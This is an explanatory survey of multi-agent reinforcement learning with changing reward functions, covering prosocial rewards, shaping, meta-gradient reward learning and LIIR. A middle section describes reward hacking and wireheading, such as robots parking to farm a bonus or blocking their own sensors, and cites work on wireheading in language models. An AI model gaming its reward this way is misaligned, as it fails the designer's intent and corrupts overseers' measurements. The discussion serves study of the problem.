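# Agents that change their own reward functions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

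## Rewards, objectives and games with several learning agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. Usually a person writes the rule that produces the reward, and training changes only the program's behaviour. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, share an environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers have also built systems in which the reward rule changes while the agents learn. An update formula can adjust the rule, agents can make agreements that change it, or selection can alter it over generations.

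### The learning loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), describes the basic cycle of reinforcement learning. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One time step later it receives a number, the reward, and observes a new state, and the cycle repeats. The reward function is the rule that turns states and actions into rewards. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The robot has to learn from these rewards when to recharge.

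A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes, usually by assigning a probability to each action. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late counts as 0.81. The agent tries to learn a policy with a high expected return.

One family of methods, policy gradients, does this by nudging the policy directly. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update for REINFORCE, one of the simplest of them. The agent acts, waits to see what return followed, and then makes the action it took more likely in proportion to that return:

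$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\gamma^{t}\,G\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad G=\sum_{k=t}^{H-1}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

Here ψ is the policy's parameters, α is the step size, G is the discounted return from step t, and H is the number of steps in the episode. Moving ψ in the direction of the gradient term makes action a more probable in state s. Suppose a robot at its first junction turns left with probability 0.5, a single parameter governs the choice, and α is 0.1. The robot turns left and receives a return of 2. With the usual logistic policy, the gradient is 0.5, so the parameter rises by 0.1 and the probability of turning left rises to about 0.525. A return of −2 would have lowered that probability to about 0.475.

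Reward enters this update only through G. If the reward function changes, the same turn at the same junction can push the policy the other way. But the change does not affect the robot's next action because, as Amato points out, policies in these models do not take reward as an input. The learning algorithm uses reward, and a trained agent can keep acting without it.

### Several learners at once

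The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of N agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state, and a reward function for each agent, r₁, …, r_N. Both the transitions and the rewards depend on every agent's action. The same learning step applies once each agent has its own parameters and return. If all the reward functions are identical, the agents form a team. If the rewards always sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Most situations lie between these two cases.

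For each agent, the other agents are part of the environment. Because they are also learning, the agent's best policy changes as their policies change, which Wong and colleagues call the moving-target problem. Reward functions that change during training are a second cause of changes in the best policy.

An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can increase its own reward by changing only its own policy. Changing an agent's reward function can therefore create or remove equilibria. A game may have several equilibria, some far worse for every agent than others.

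A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose when all do so. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a football team whose opponents' manager promises a large payment to the first player to score an own goal. Another example is two delivery robots that keep meeting at a narrow corridor. If they take turns giving way, each delivers 3 parcels an hour. If one pushes past while the other gives way, the one that pushes delivers 4 and the other delivers 1. If both push, each delivers 2. Each robot delivers more by pushing, whatever the other does, so both push and deliver 2 instead of 3. Suppose each robot's reward also includes a bonus, worth 2 parcels, for giving way. Giving way then earns 5 rather than 4 if the other robot gives way, and 3 rather than 2 if it pushes. The equilibrium is now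 for both to give way, although the bonus changes neither the corridor nor the number of parcels that each combination of actions delivers.

Credit assignment means working out which action by which agent caused a result. This is hard when a team of robots shares one reward per shift, because a robot that blocked a corridor receives the same reward as the robots that worked around it. Du and colleagues note that some agents then become complacent, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

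### The designer's objective and the internal reward

The designer's objective, the fixed measure by which the designer judges success, is the number of parcels delivered. The internal reward is what the robot learns from, and it can include things the designer doesn't value for their own sake, such as the bonus for giving way. Most research treats the objective and the internal reward as the same, but Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked when a designer does better by separating them.

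In one experiment, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. Each time the bird eats, a new worm appears at the end of another corridor, and the bird cannot see it until the two are in the same square. The designer measures success by the number of worms eaten. The bird's internal reward was a weighted sum of two features, one for having eaten and one that grows with the time since the bird last took the same action in the same place. With all the weight on eating, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 of a bird that moved at random. The best weights the search found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the time-based feature, nearly seven times as much, and with them the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. A bird that could also keep track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153.

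The internal reward helped because the bird was limited. In a companion experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but restricted how far ahead it could plan. Once it could plan eight steps, enough to reach any worm, no internal reward beat the plain worm count. They conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate internal reward. All practical agents have limits, and each agent in a group also sees only its own part of the environment. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows in its formal model for a designer who observes more than the agent does. The operator of the delivery robots, for example, can count parcels across the building, which a robot that sees only one corridor could not do.

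In that case the gap between objective and reward is deliberate. It can also arise by accident, because preferences are hard to write down exactly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from this difficulty. Either kind of gap makes reward hacking possible, which means raising the measured reward in ways that fail the designer's intention. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each parcel it delivers, plus 0.1 for every time step in which its stretch of corridor is clear. Over a shift of 100 steps, a working robot delivers 6 parcels, has a clear corridor half the time, and earns 11. A robot that parks in a side bay delivers nothing and earns 10. If the bonus is doubled to 0.2, the working robot earns 16 and the parked robot earns 20.

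Skalse and colleagues (2022) turned this into a definition, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates: a stand-in reward is hackable if it ranks one policy strictly above another and the true reward ranks that policy strictly below the other. The parked robot example meets this definition. The definition does not depend on the size of the damage, and a hackable reward may still train a useful policy.

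Wireheading is reward hacking in which an agent controls the reward signal or its measurement instead of doing the task. An example from Amodei and colleagues (2016), retold in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess. It might make messes to clean them up, which is ordinary reward hacking, or close its cameras, which is wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) formally defines a wireheading action as one that affects the agent's observation directly, whereas a task action affects it only through the state of the world. By that test, the parked delivery robot is hacking its reward but not wireheading, while a robot that tapes over the corridor sensor is wireheading.

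### What counts as rewriting a reward

Sutton and Barto's chapter places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Taken strictly, this rules out an agent that rewrites its own reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the environment into the outside world and an internal environment. The internal environment produces the reward signals and lies within the animal or robot, but outside the part that learns the policy. Under this division, an agent that changes its own reward is a whole robot or program in which one part alters the reward function that another part learns from.

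An agent can change in many ways without changing its reward function. Many learners constantly revise their estimates of the return to expect from each state, all under a fixed reward function. Tampering with the function's input doesn't change the function either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, for example, Metoyer (2026) gave agents an action that set their simulated needs, which were inputs to the reward function, to zero.

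Whether a reward function has changed depends partly on what counts as part of the state. Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that a changing reward function can always be described as a fixed one over a larger state that includes the agent's current goals. Leaving the reward's own parameters out of the state is a useful convention. Under it, a rewrite occurs when the same state and actions start to give the learner a different reward. For example, raising the corridor bonus from 0.1 to 0.2 during training is a rewrite, but giving a smaller reward for charging when the battery is nearly full is not, because the battery level is part of the state.

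The remaining questions are who changes the reward function and what standard determines whether the change is kept. In the table, "payoff" means what an agent earns in the game, before any bonus or payment.

| Who changes the reward | Standard for keeping a change | Among the delivery robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, once training starts (fixed-reward training) | None | 1 per parcel and 0.1 per clear step, to the end |
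| The designer | The designer's objective | An engineer raises the bonus when deliveries stall |
| The agent, by a built-in update rule | The designer's objective | Each robot shifts its own bonus in the direction that raises the team's deliveries |
| Agents by agreement | Each agent's own payoff | Two robots pass each other a fifth of their parcel rewards because both expect to earn more |
| Another agent | The giver's own payoff | One robot pays another to give way |
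| Selection over generations | Survival | Robots with few deliveries drop out, and copies of the rest carry slightly altered bonuses |
| The agent | The internal reward itself | A robot keeps whichever bonus makes its own score highest |

A designer can adjust the reward closely to the learner's current behaviour. In a worked case in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the learner begins by choosing all its actions equally often. The first reward punishes only the worst action and the learner drops it, the next reward punishes the two worst, and so on. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) gives each agent a teacher who compares pairs of recorded segments of behaviour. At intervals the algorithm refits each agent's reward model to those comparisons, adds the models together, and relabels all the stored experience. Without the relabelling,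 the agents would keep learning from rewards computed with the old function.

*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) describes an early system with a built-in update rule. It computed how an agent's fitness varied with its reward function and changed the reward function to increase fitness. Multi-agent systems do the same with the meta-gradient, the derivative of later performance with respect to the parameters of the reward used in an earlier learning step.

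Real systems do not always fit in one row. In *Value Internalization* (2024), a caregiver's feedback trains a model inside the learner, and the model keeps generating rewards after the caregiver has gone. Another agent therefore changes the reward, and the standard is that agent's approval. Selection is also hard to classify. Singh and colleagues score each reward function by the fitness of an agent that spends a lifetime learning from it, but in a computer experiment somebody has to write the fitness function, so "survival" may just be the designer's objective.

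In most published systems, agents change their rewards only by adjusting the parameters of a reward term, using a rule that the designer chose. *ARMS* (2026) gives the common form, in which agent i receives its original reward plus an extra term F with parameters θ, and θ is the only part of the reward that training changes. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025), which studies groups of language models that reason together, combines three reward components with weights that sum to one. It adjusts the weights by gradient steps that reduce the squared gap between received and expected reward. Although the designers chose this rule, it does not measure whether the answers are good, and the weights could in principle drift towards whichever component is easiest to predict.

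Two systems go further and rewrite the code of the reward function. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model can add or remove components as well as change their weights. In *CRAFT* (2025), which trains teams of robots, a language model receives a failed reward function with advice on how to improve it, and must return a new one whose total stays between 0 and 1. But the model that edits the reward is separate from the robots that learn from it, and the designers set the procedure it follows.

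Few systems let an agent edit its own reward freely. Gershman comes closest, with an agent that selects its reward function by a standard computed from its internal state. Gershman worries that such an agent could declare every state rewarding, and proposes judging a reward function by expected prediction error, the difference between the return the agent will get and the return it forecasts. If every state is rewarding and the agent knows it, the difference is zero, so the agent gains nothing by this standard. An agent might instead keep its forecasts poor so that its returns keep exceeding them. Gershman answers that an agent that learns slowly also collects less reward, so the standard has to give some weight to reward itself.

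## Cooperative tasks that fixed-reward training fails to solve

Agents with fixed rewards fail at some cooperative tasks, which is one reason to let rewards change. They can fail for three reasons, and whether a task needs a new reward function depends on which one applies. The rewards may leave each agent worse off for cooperating, so that cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooperation may be an equilibrium that the learners never reach. Or the environment may have changed since the designer wrote the reward, so that the behaviour the reward encourages no longer serves the designer's objective.

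### When cooperation is not an equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one agent's payoffs, and the other agent's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The pair earns 6 in total if both agents cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, but each agent earns more by defecting, whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates with probability p, an agent earns 3p on average by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, by defecting. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, an advantage that shrinks as the partner cooperates less but never falls below 1. If both agents start by cooperating half the time, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 1.5, so policy-gradient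 updates make both agents defect more often.

A better learning algorithm, with more exploration or more accurate credit assignment, would only bring the agents to mutual defection sooner, because these rewards favour defection. Changing the reward can help, as the bonus for giving way did in the corridor and a large enough reward exchange does here.

Repeating the game can also help, even if the payoffs in each round stay the same. Suppose the agents play forever with a discount factor of 0.9, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Defecting immediately yields 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14 after discounting. Neither agent gains by defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium, as it is for any discount factor of at least 0.5. But the agents must be able to observe and remember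 earlier rounds. Otherwise, their policies can't respond to a defection, and defecting gives a higher payoff in every round, as before.

### When learners miss a cooperative equilibrium

In a stag hunt, cooperation is a risky equilibrium. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both cooperate by choosing stag, each earns 4. A hunter who is the only one to choose stag earns 0, and a hunter who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Both choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

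| Agent's choice, partner's choice | Agent's own payoff | Average of both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4 | 4 |
| Stag, hare | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hare, stag | 3 | 1.5 |
| Hare, hare | 3 | 3 |

A selfish agent whose partner hunts stag with probability p expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so it chooses stag only if p is above 0.75. If the agent's internal reward is instead the average of its own and its partner's payoffs, stag is worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and hare 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so stag is better whenever p is above 0.375. Averaging leaves both equilibria in place, but the agent needs much less confidence in its partner to choose stag.

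Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied this change of reward, which they call prosociality. Agent i learns from

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

where R is each agent's own payoff. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 gives both payoffs equal weight. In the game above, the threshold for choosing stag is 0.75(1 − α).

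In the model, each agent holds a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, chooses the better action given that belief, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner did. The agents settle on stag if both beliefs start above the threshold and on hare if both start below it. If one starts above and one below, the result depends on the details of the learning rule. If each belief is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, two selfish agents are certain to end at stag in 6% of cases and at hare in 56%. These figures change to 39% and 14% if both agents average their payoffs, and to 16% and 28% if only one does.

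A designer who controls only one agent can still make it more likely that both choose stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more prosocial enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to stag, and that stag is the only stable outcome once one agent's α exceeds some value. In the game above that value is 1, at which an agent cares only about its partner's payoff. They warn that an agent with α close to 1 may learn a policy that is bad for itself and for the pair, and their experiments used only α values of 0 and 0.5.

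In the experiments with a two-agent stag hunt, one prosocial policy-gradient learner helped almost as much as two, though neither arrangement guaranteed success. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt stag. When every agent played with every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In another five-player game, each agent's effort reduced its own payoff, and the group's success depended on the lowest effort any agent made. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial. An agent that raises its effort alone lowers its own payoff without raising anyone else's, so including the others' payoffs in its reward gives it no reason to go first.

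Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried multi-step games on a five-by-five grid. In one, two agents could pick young plants for 1 point, or wait and pick mature ones, which gave both agents 2 points. A single prosocial agent helped, because agents moving at random often came across mature plants, and once one agent had learned to wait, the other learned it easily. In a grid version of the stag hunt, a single prosocial agent helped little. The stag chased whichever agent was closer, so that agent usually met it alone and learned to keep away, even if it was prosocial. When the researchers made the stag run away instead, hunting together was still an equilibrium, but the agents never learned to do it because their random early movements rarely put both of them on the stag at once.

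Prosocial rewards carry a risk outside stag hunts. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that in a social dilemma, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent. An agent that values the average of both players' payoffs always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. If its partner cooperates, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2.5, and if its partner defects, it values cooperating at 2.5 and defecting at 1. A selfish partner will defect and earn 5, while the prosocial agent earns 0.

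### Hidden gifts

Learners can miss a cooperative solution even when cooperating carries no risk. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) presents a task in which one agent must help another without being seen to do so. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid with two locked doors, one for each agent, and a single key. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. To succeed, one agent has to find the key, open its own door and then drop the key for the other to use. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet.

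Malenfant and Richards gave an agent a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and gave each agent another 1 when both doors were open. An agent loses no reward by dropping the key after using it, and can raise its total from 0.5 to 1.5, so the cooperative solution is an equilibrium. It is hard to learn because the larger reward arrives late, and only if the partner has already learned to pick up a key and open a door. Until then, an agent that drops the key earns no more than one that keeps it.

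Nine algorithms were trained for 10,000 episodes each, in ten separate runs, and every policy had a memory of past observations. Several of the algorithms came from research on credit assignment. COMA, for example, compares the action an agent took with the alternatives it had, while VDN, QMIX and QTRAN combine separate estimates for each agent into an estimate of the team's return. All nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, an algorithm designed to explore more widely, stopped dropping the key altogether. MAPPO and SAF, a method in which agents communicate, still learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key. IPPO agents also opened their own doors and kept dropping the key, but whenever one agent dropped it more often, the other dropped it less.

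Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Adding each agent's last action to its inputs helped only the simplest learners, which used an ordinary policy gradient with a separate network to estimate returns. They then opened both doors far more often than agents acting at random. Previously, an agent had no direct record of having dropped the key, but with its last action as an input, its memory could link the drop to the later reward. Shuffling the order of eight remembered actions brought success close to zero, which supports this explanation. The more elaborate algorithms still failed with the extra input, so the missing information was only part of the problem.

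The successful agents were still erratic, and Malenfant and Richards traced this to the partner's learning. The shared reward depends on what the partner does, and the partner's policy keeps changing, but the usual policy gradient treats it as fixed. They added a correction term:

$$\nabla_{\Theta^i} J=\mathbb{E}\left[Q\,\nabla_{\Theta^i}\log\pi^i(a\mid o)+\nabla_{\Theta^i}\nabla_{\Theta^j}J_c\,\Psi\right]$$

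The first term is the usual policy gradient, with Q as the expected return from action a after observation o. In the second term, J_c is the expected shared reward, and the double derivative measures how a change in agent i's parameters alters the effect of a change in agent j's. Ψ rescales this term by the reciprocal of an average log-probability of the final action. A simpler version, self-correction, uses only the agent's own parameters, so it doesn't need access to the partner's policy, but the agent must be able to identify which part of its reward is shared.

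Over 26,000 episodes, the agents with and without self-correction all reached fairly high success rates, and those with it varied least. The last-action input therefore accounted for most of the success and self-correction made it more reliable, though neither changed the rewards.

In supplementary experiments that may not have been peer reviewed, Malenfant and Richards also tried changing the reward function for the agents that could see their last action. A penalty for each step an agent kept the key after opening its door (they give its size as both 0.5 and 1) led the agents to avoid the key entirely. Small random rewards scattered around the normal ones sharply reduced success. Removing the shared reward eliminated joint success, and removing the individual rewards severely reduced it. The only change that helped was a bonus of 1 the first time an agent dropped the key after opening its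 door. It made success rise faster, but the designer had to know in advance which action the agents needed to learn.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria alone

Such hints can misfire. Suppose a robot earns a bonus of 1 for every step towards a delivery point. It can step forward, step back and step forward again, collecting the bonus each time without delivering anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to write a bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

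$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. Let the robot's potential be minus its distance from the delivery point, and take γ = 1 for simplicity. Moving from four squares away to three earns −3 − (−4), or 1, and moving back costs 1, so pacing to and fro earns nothing. Over an episode of T steps the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to

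$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so if the potential is zero at the end of every episode, all policies gain or lose the same amount from a given start, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change of this kind can lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

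The result also holds for multiple agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, and shaping does not change its best policies. Shaping therefore neither creates nor removes equilibria. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit Devlin and Kudenko (2011) with proving that shaping preserves optimal behaviour in multi-agent learning.

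Potential-based shaping therefore cannot produce cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Both actions end the game, so the potential adds the same amount to each, and defecting still yields 1 + p more than cooperating. The bonus for giving way in the corridor could change the equilibrium because it rewarded one action over the other in the same situation.

Shaping can change where learning starts. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, called a Q-value. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with Q-values based on the potential. In a game with several equilibria, different initial Q-values can lead to a different equilibrium. This requires a task with intermediate states. In the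 one-round stag hunt, shaping leaves the threshold at 0.75, but in a grid version a designer could give a higher potential to states in which both hunters are close to the stag.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues used shaping on tasks with many intermediate states. Two or four agents had to reach numbered tokens in a set order, in rooms whose doors opened only while an agent stood on a matching button. The team earned a reward of 1 only when every agent had finished. Rewarding each agent only for its own tokens would have given it no reason to hold a door for the others, so the researchers kept the team reward and added shaping, with each agent's potential set to 1 once it completed its own task and 0 before. Without shaping, no version of their method escaped poor solutions. With shaping, agents trained with the full method learned to hold doors for one another and completed about 82% of test tasks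 in one two-agent layout and 74% in the four-agent version. However, all the agents could see the whole grid, which removes much of the difficulty of the hidden-gifts task.

### When the environment changes

A reward that once produced good behaviour can also become outdated. Suppose the corridor is widened so that two delivery robots can pass each other. Each could now deliver 4 parcels an hour, while a robot that steps aside still delivers 3. But with the old bonus of 2 for giving way, stepping aside earns 5 rather than 4, so the robots keep doing it. Further training won't help, because stepping aside is the best policy under their reward.

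A change in conditions can make an internal reward wrong only if that reward contains something besides the designer's objective. Robots rewarded only for parcels would have to learn new routes, but their reward would still be right. The bonus once solved a problem, but its usefulness depended on the width of the corridor. A designer can revise such a term by hand, or selection over generations can revise it as conditions change.

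### Cooperation under unchanged rewards

When cooperation is an equilibrium, calling a task "unsolvable" means little without saying which learner failed, what it could observe and how long it trained. *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) describes a small example where training time mattered. Two agents repeatedly choose between a high and a low reward, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. The fair solution is to take turns. When the researchers changed the internal reward so that an agent lost half of any amount by which its partner had out-earned it over the last two rounds, turn-taking appeared within 10,000 rounds. It always appeared with the original reward too, given a discount factor above 0.995, a low learning rate and more than 100,000 rounds.

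That result is from the version where each agent makes one choice per round. When agents could change direction on the way, those with the original reward learned to switch back and forth endlessly to put off the decision, and raising the discount factor eliminated turn-taking. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla describe their results for the original reward as work in progress.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides a stronger counter-example. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 100 rounds at a time. Agents earned 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 2 and its partner lost 1. Each learning agent's network could take in the whole history of the game. The agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed opponents, whose chances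 of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round were set at random. The agents had to work out from the play what kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues found that agents trained this way came to cooperate with one another, both with a standard actor-critic method and with a new method that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers kept the fixed opponents but told each agent who its partner was, although extra information had made cooperation possible in the hidden-gifts task.

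To explain this, the researchers first trained an agent against the fixed opponents alone. It learned to recognise an opponent's habits within a game and adapt to them. They then froze this agent and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned to extort the frozen agent by cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for it, while defecting often enough to take the larger share. Finally, they trained two such extorters against each other, and each pushed the other towards full cooperation. An agent that already knows who its partner is doesn't need to adapt during the game, so an extorter has nothing to exploit and the process never starts.

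The evidence for the last step is weaker for the actor-critic method. Its extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection. In theory, if both agents know that round 100 is the last, each should defect in it. Cooperating in round 99 then can't change what happens in round 100, so each should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Weis and colleagues argue that for networks as small as theirs, 100 rounds are close enough to an endless game. If so, cooperation may depend partly on the agents' inability to keep track of the end, and more capable agents might stop cooperating.

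The method also required the designers to supply a varied population of opponents, although they did not change the rewards. It also relies on the game being repeated. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating against every opponent, so no choice of training partners would make cooperation the better option.

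## Learning an internal reward from the team's results

The bonus for dropping the key helped in the hidden-gifts task because Malenfant and Richards already knew which action to reward. Agents can also learn such a bonus from the team's results. Each agent adds an adjustable term to its own reward, updates its policy using the combined reward, and then adjusts the term in the direction that would have made the policy update raise the team's score more. The team's score is the designer's objective and stays fixed.

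### The optimal reward problem

The idea comes from research on single agents. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg defined the optimal reward problem, which asks which reward function an agent with particular limits should learn from to score highest on the designer's separate, fixed objective. If the objective is itself one of the candidate reward functions, learning from the best candidate works at least as well as learning from the objective. It can work much better, as it did for the worm-eating bird, whose best reward came mostly from taking actions it had not taken recently.

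Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, state the problem formally. An agent starts with a random policy, θ₀, and a task m that comes from some range of tasks. It then has a lifetime of L steps, usually many episodes long, in which it keeps updating its policy from an internal reward with parameters η. The score of those parameters is

$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,m}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[G^{\text{life}}\right]\right],\qquad G^{\text{life}}=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1},$$

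where r is the designer's reward. The internal reward does not appear in the return. It affects the score only by changing what the agent learns and therefore what it does. Because the return covers the whole lifetime, an internal reward that leads to good behaviour too late also scores badly.

The first researchers on this problem searched exhaustively for good reward functions. Zheng and colleagues note that this limited them to simple functions, such as a preference for certain objects. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six weights takes a million agent lifetimes. With two agents that have six weights each, it takes a trillion.

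Liu, Singh, Lewis and Qin (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, extended the problem to teams. The agents in a team share one payoff, and the designer judges the team only by that payoff, but each agent can have a different internal reward. Each agent planned with its own reward function and adjusted that function by gradient steps as it gained experience. In two simple domains, these teams did better than teams in which every agent used the given team reward, even when the comparison accounted for the computing time that reward learning took.

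They also found that individual rewards could lead to better specialisation of roles than any shared reward, including one the team had learned. For example, if two identical delivery robots cannot communicate, have the same reward and see the same list of parcels, both set off for the nearest one. If one robot earns a little extra reward in the north wing and the other a little extra in the south wing, they divide the building between them. The designer does not care which robot works in which wing, so neither preference is part of the objective.

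### One meta-gradient step

Searching by gradient requires computing how a small change in an agent's reward would affect the team's later results. This effect is called the meta-gradient, and a very small example shows how to calculate it.

An agent helps with probability p = σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is its only policy parameter. At x = 0, p is 0.5 and its slope with respect to x is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The agent's partner also helps with probability 0.5. The team earns 10 if both help and nothing otherwise. The agent's internal reward is a bonus b for helping, which starts at zero, and the learning rate is 1.

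The inner step updates the policy from the internal reward. The expected bonus is bp, and its derivative with respect to x is 0.25b, so the new parameter is x′ = 0.25b. The outer step then considers the team's return under the new policy, which is

$$J=10\times 0.5\times\sigma(x')=5\,\sigma(x').$$

By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the bonus, at b = 0, is

$$\frac{dJ}{db}=\frac{dJ}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dx'}\cdot\frac{dx'}{db}=5\times 0.25\times 0.25=0.3125.$$

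The derivative is positive, so the agent should raise its bonus. The learning rate is again 1, so the bonus becomes 0.3125. The next inner step moves x to about 0.078 and the probability of helping to about 0.52, and the team's expected return rises from 2.5 to about 2.6.

The bonus does not count towards J, the team's return. If the outer step raised the internal reward instead, the bonus would keep growing whatever the partner did.

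The inner step in this example ignores the team reward, which makes the effect of the bonus easier to see. If the agent learned from both, the team reward alone would take its probability of helping to 0.78 in one step, and the derivative with respect to the bonus would fall to about 0.22.

With one choice and one bonus, as in this example, the agent gains nothing from learning a bonus instead of training directly on the team reward. The meta-gradient is positive exactly when helping more would raise the team's return, and an ordinary policy gradient on the team reward would push the agent in the same direction. Any advantage has to come from longer tasks, where a learned reward can arrive sooner than the team's reward, or can differ between agents that receive the same team reward.

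### LIIR

Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, applied the meta-gradient to teams of this kind. They built on *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), which had derived a similar method for a single agent. LIIR stands for "learning individual intrinsic reward", and intrinsic reward here means the learned part of the internal reward. Agent i learns from

$$r_i=r^{\text{team}}+\lambda\,r_i^{\text{in}}(o_i,a_i;\eta_i).$$

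The first term is the reward the whole team receives. The second term, weighted by λ, is the output of a neural network that takes agent i's observation and action as input.

Training repeats a short cycle. The team first plays with its current policies and records what happened. For each agent, a network called a proxy critic then estimates the return from the combined reward. Its estimates yield an advantage, A, which measures how much better the agent's action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. The agent updates its policy parameters θ with this advantage:

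$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,A_i.$$

This is the inner step of the worked example, except that it includes the team reward as well as the individual term. A separate critic estimates the return from the team reward alone, and the outer step uses it to adjust the individual term:

$$\eta_i\leftarrow\eta_i+\beta\,\frac{\partial J^{\text{team}}}{\partial\theta_i'}\,\frac{\partial\theta_i'}{\partial\eta_i}.$$

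The first of the two derivatives measures how the team's return depends on the agent's new policy. In the worked example, its value was 5 × 0.25, or 1.25. The second measures how the new policy depends on the reward parameters, and its value was 0.25. The next cycle starts from the new policies and the new rewards.

LIIR uses information about the whole team during training, but each trained agent acts on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training for decentralised execution. The reward networks are not needed after training.

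The main tests were four battles in the strategy video game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. Two used teams of three and eight marines, and the other two used teams of five and eight that mixed short-range and long-range units. The team earned reward for winning and for damaging or killing enemy units. LIIR gave the individual term a weight of 0.01, and other values made little difference. The comparison methods included independent learners, COMA and QMIX, all of which learned from the team reward.

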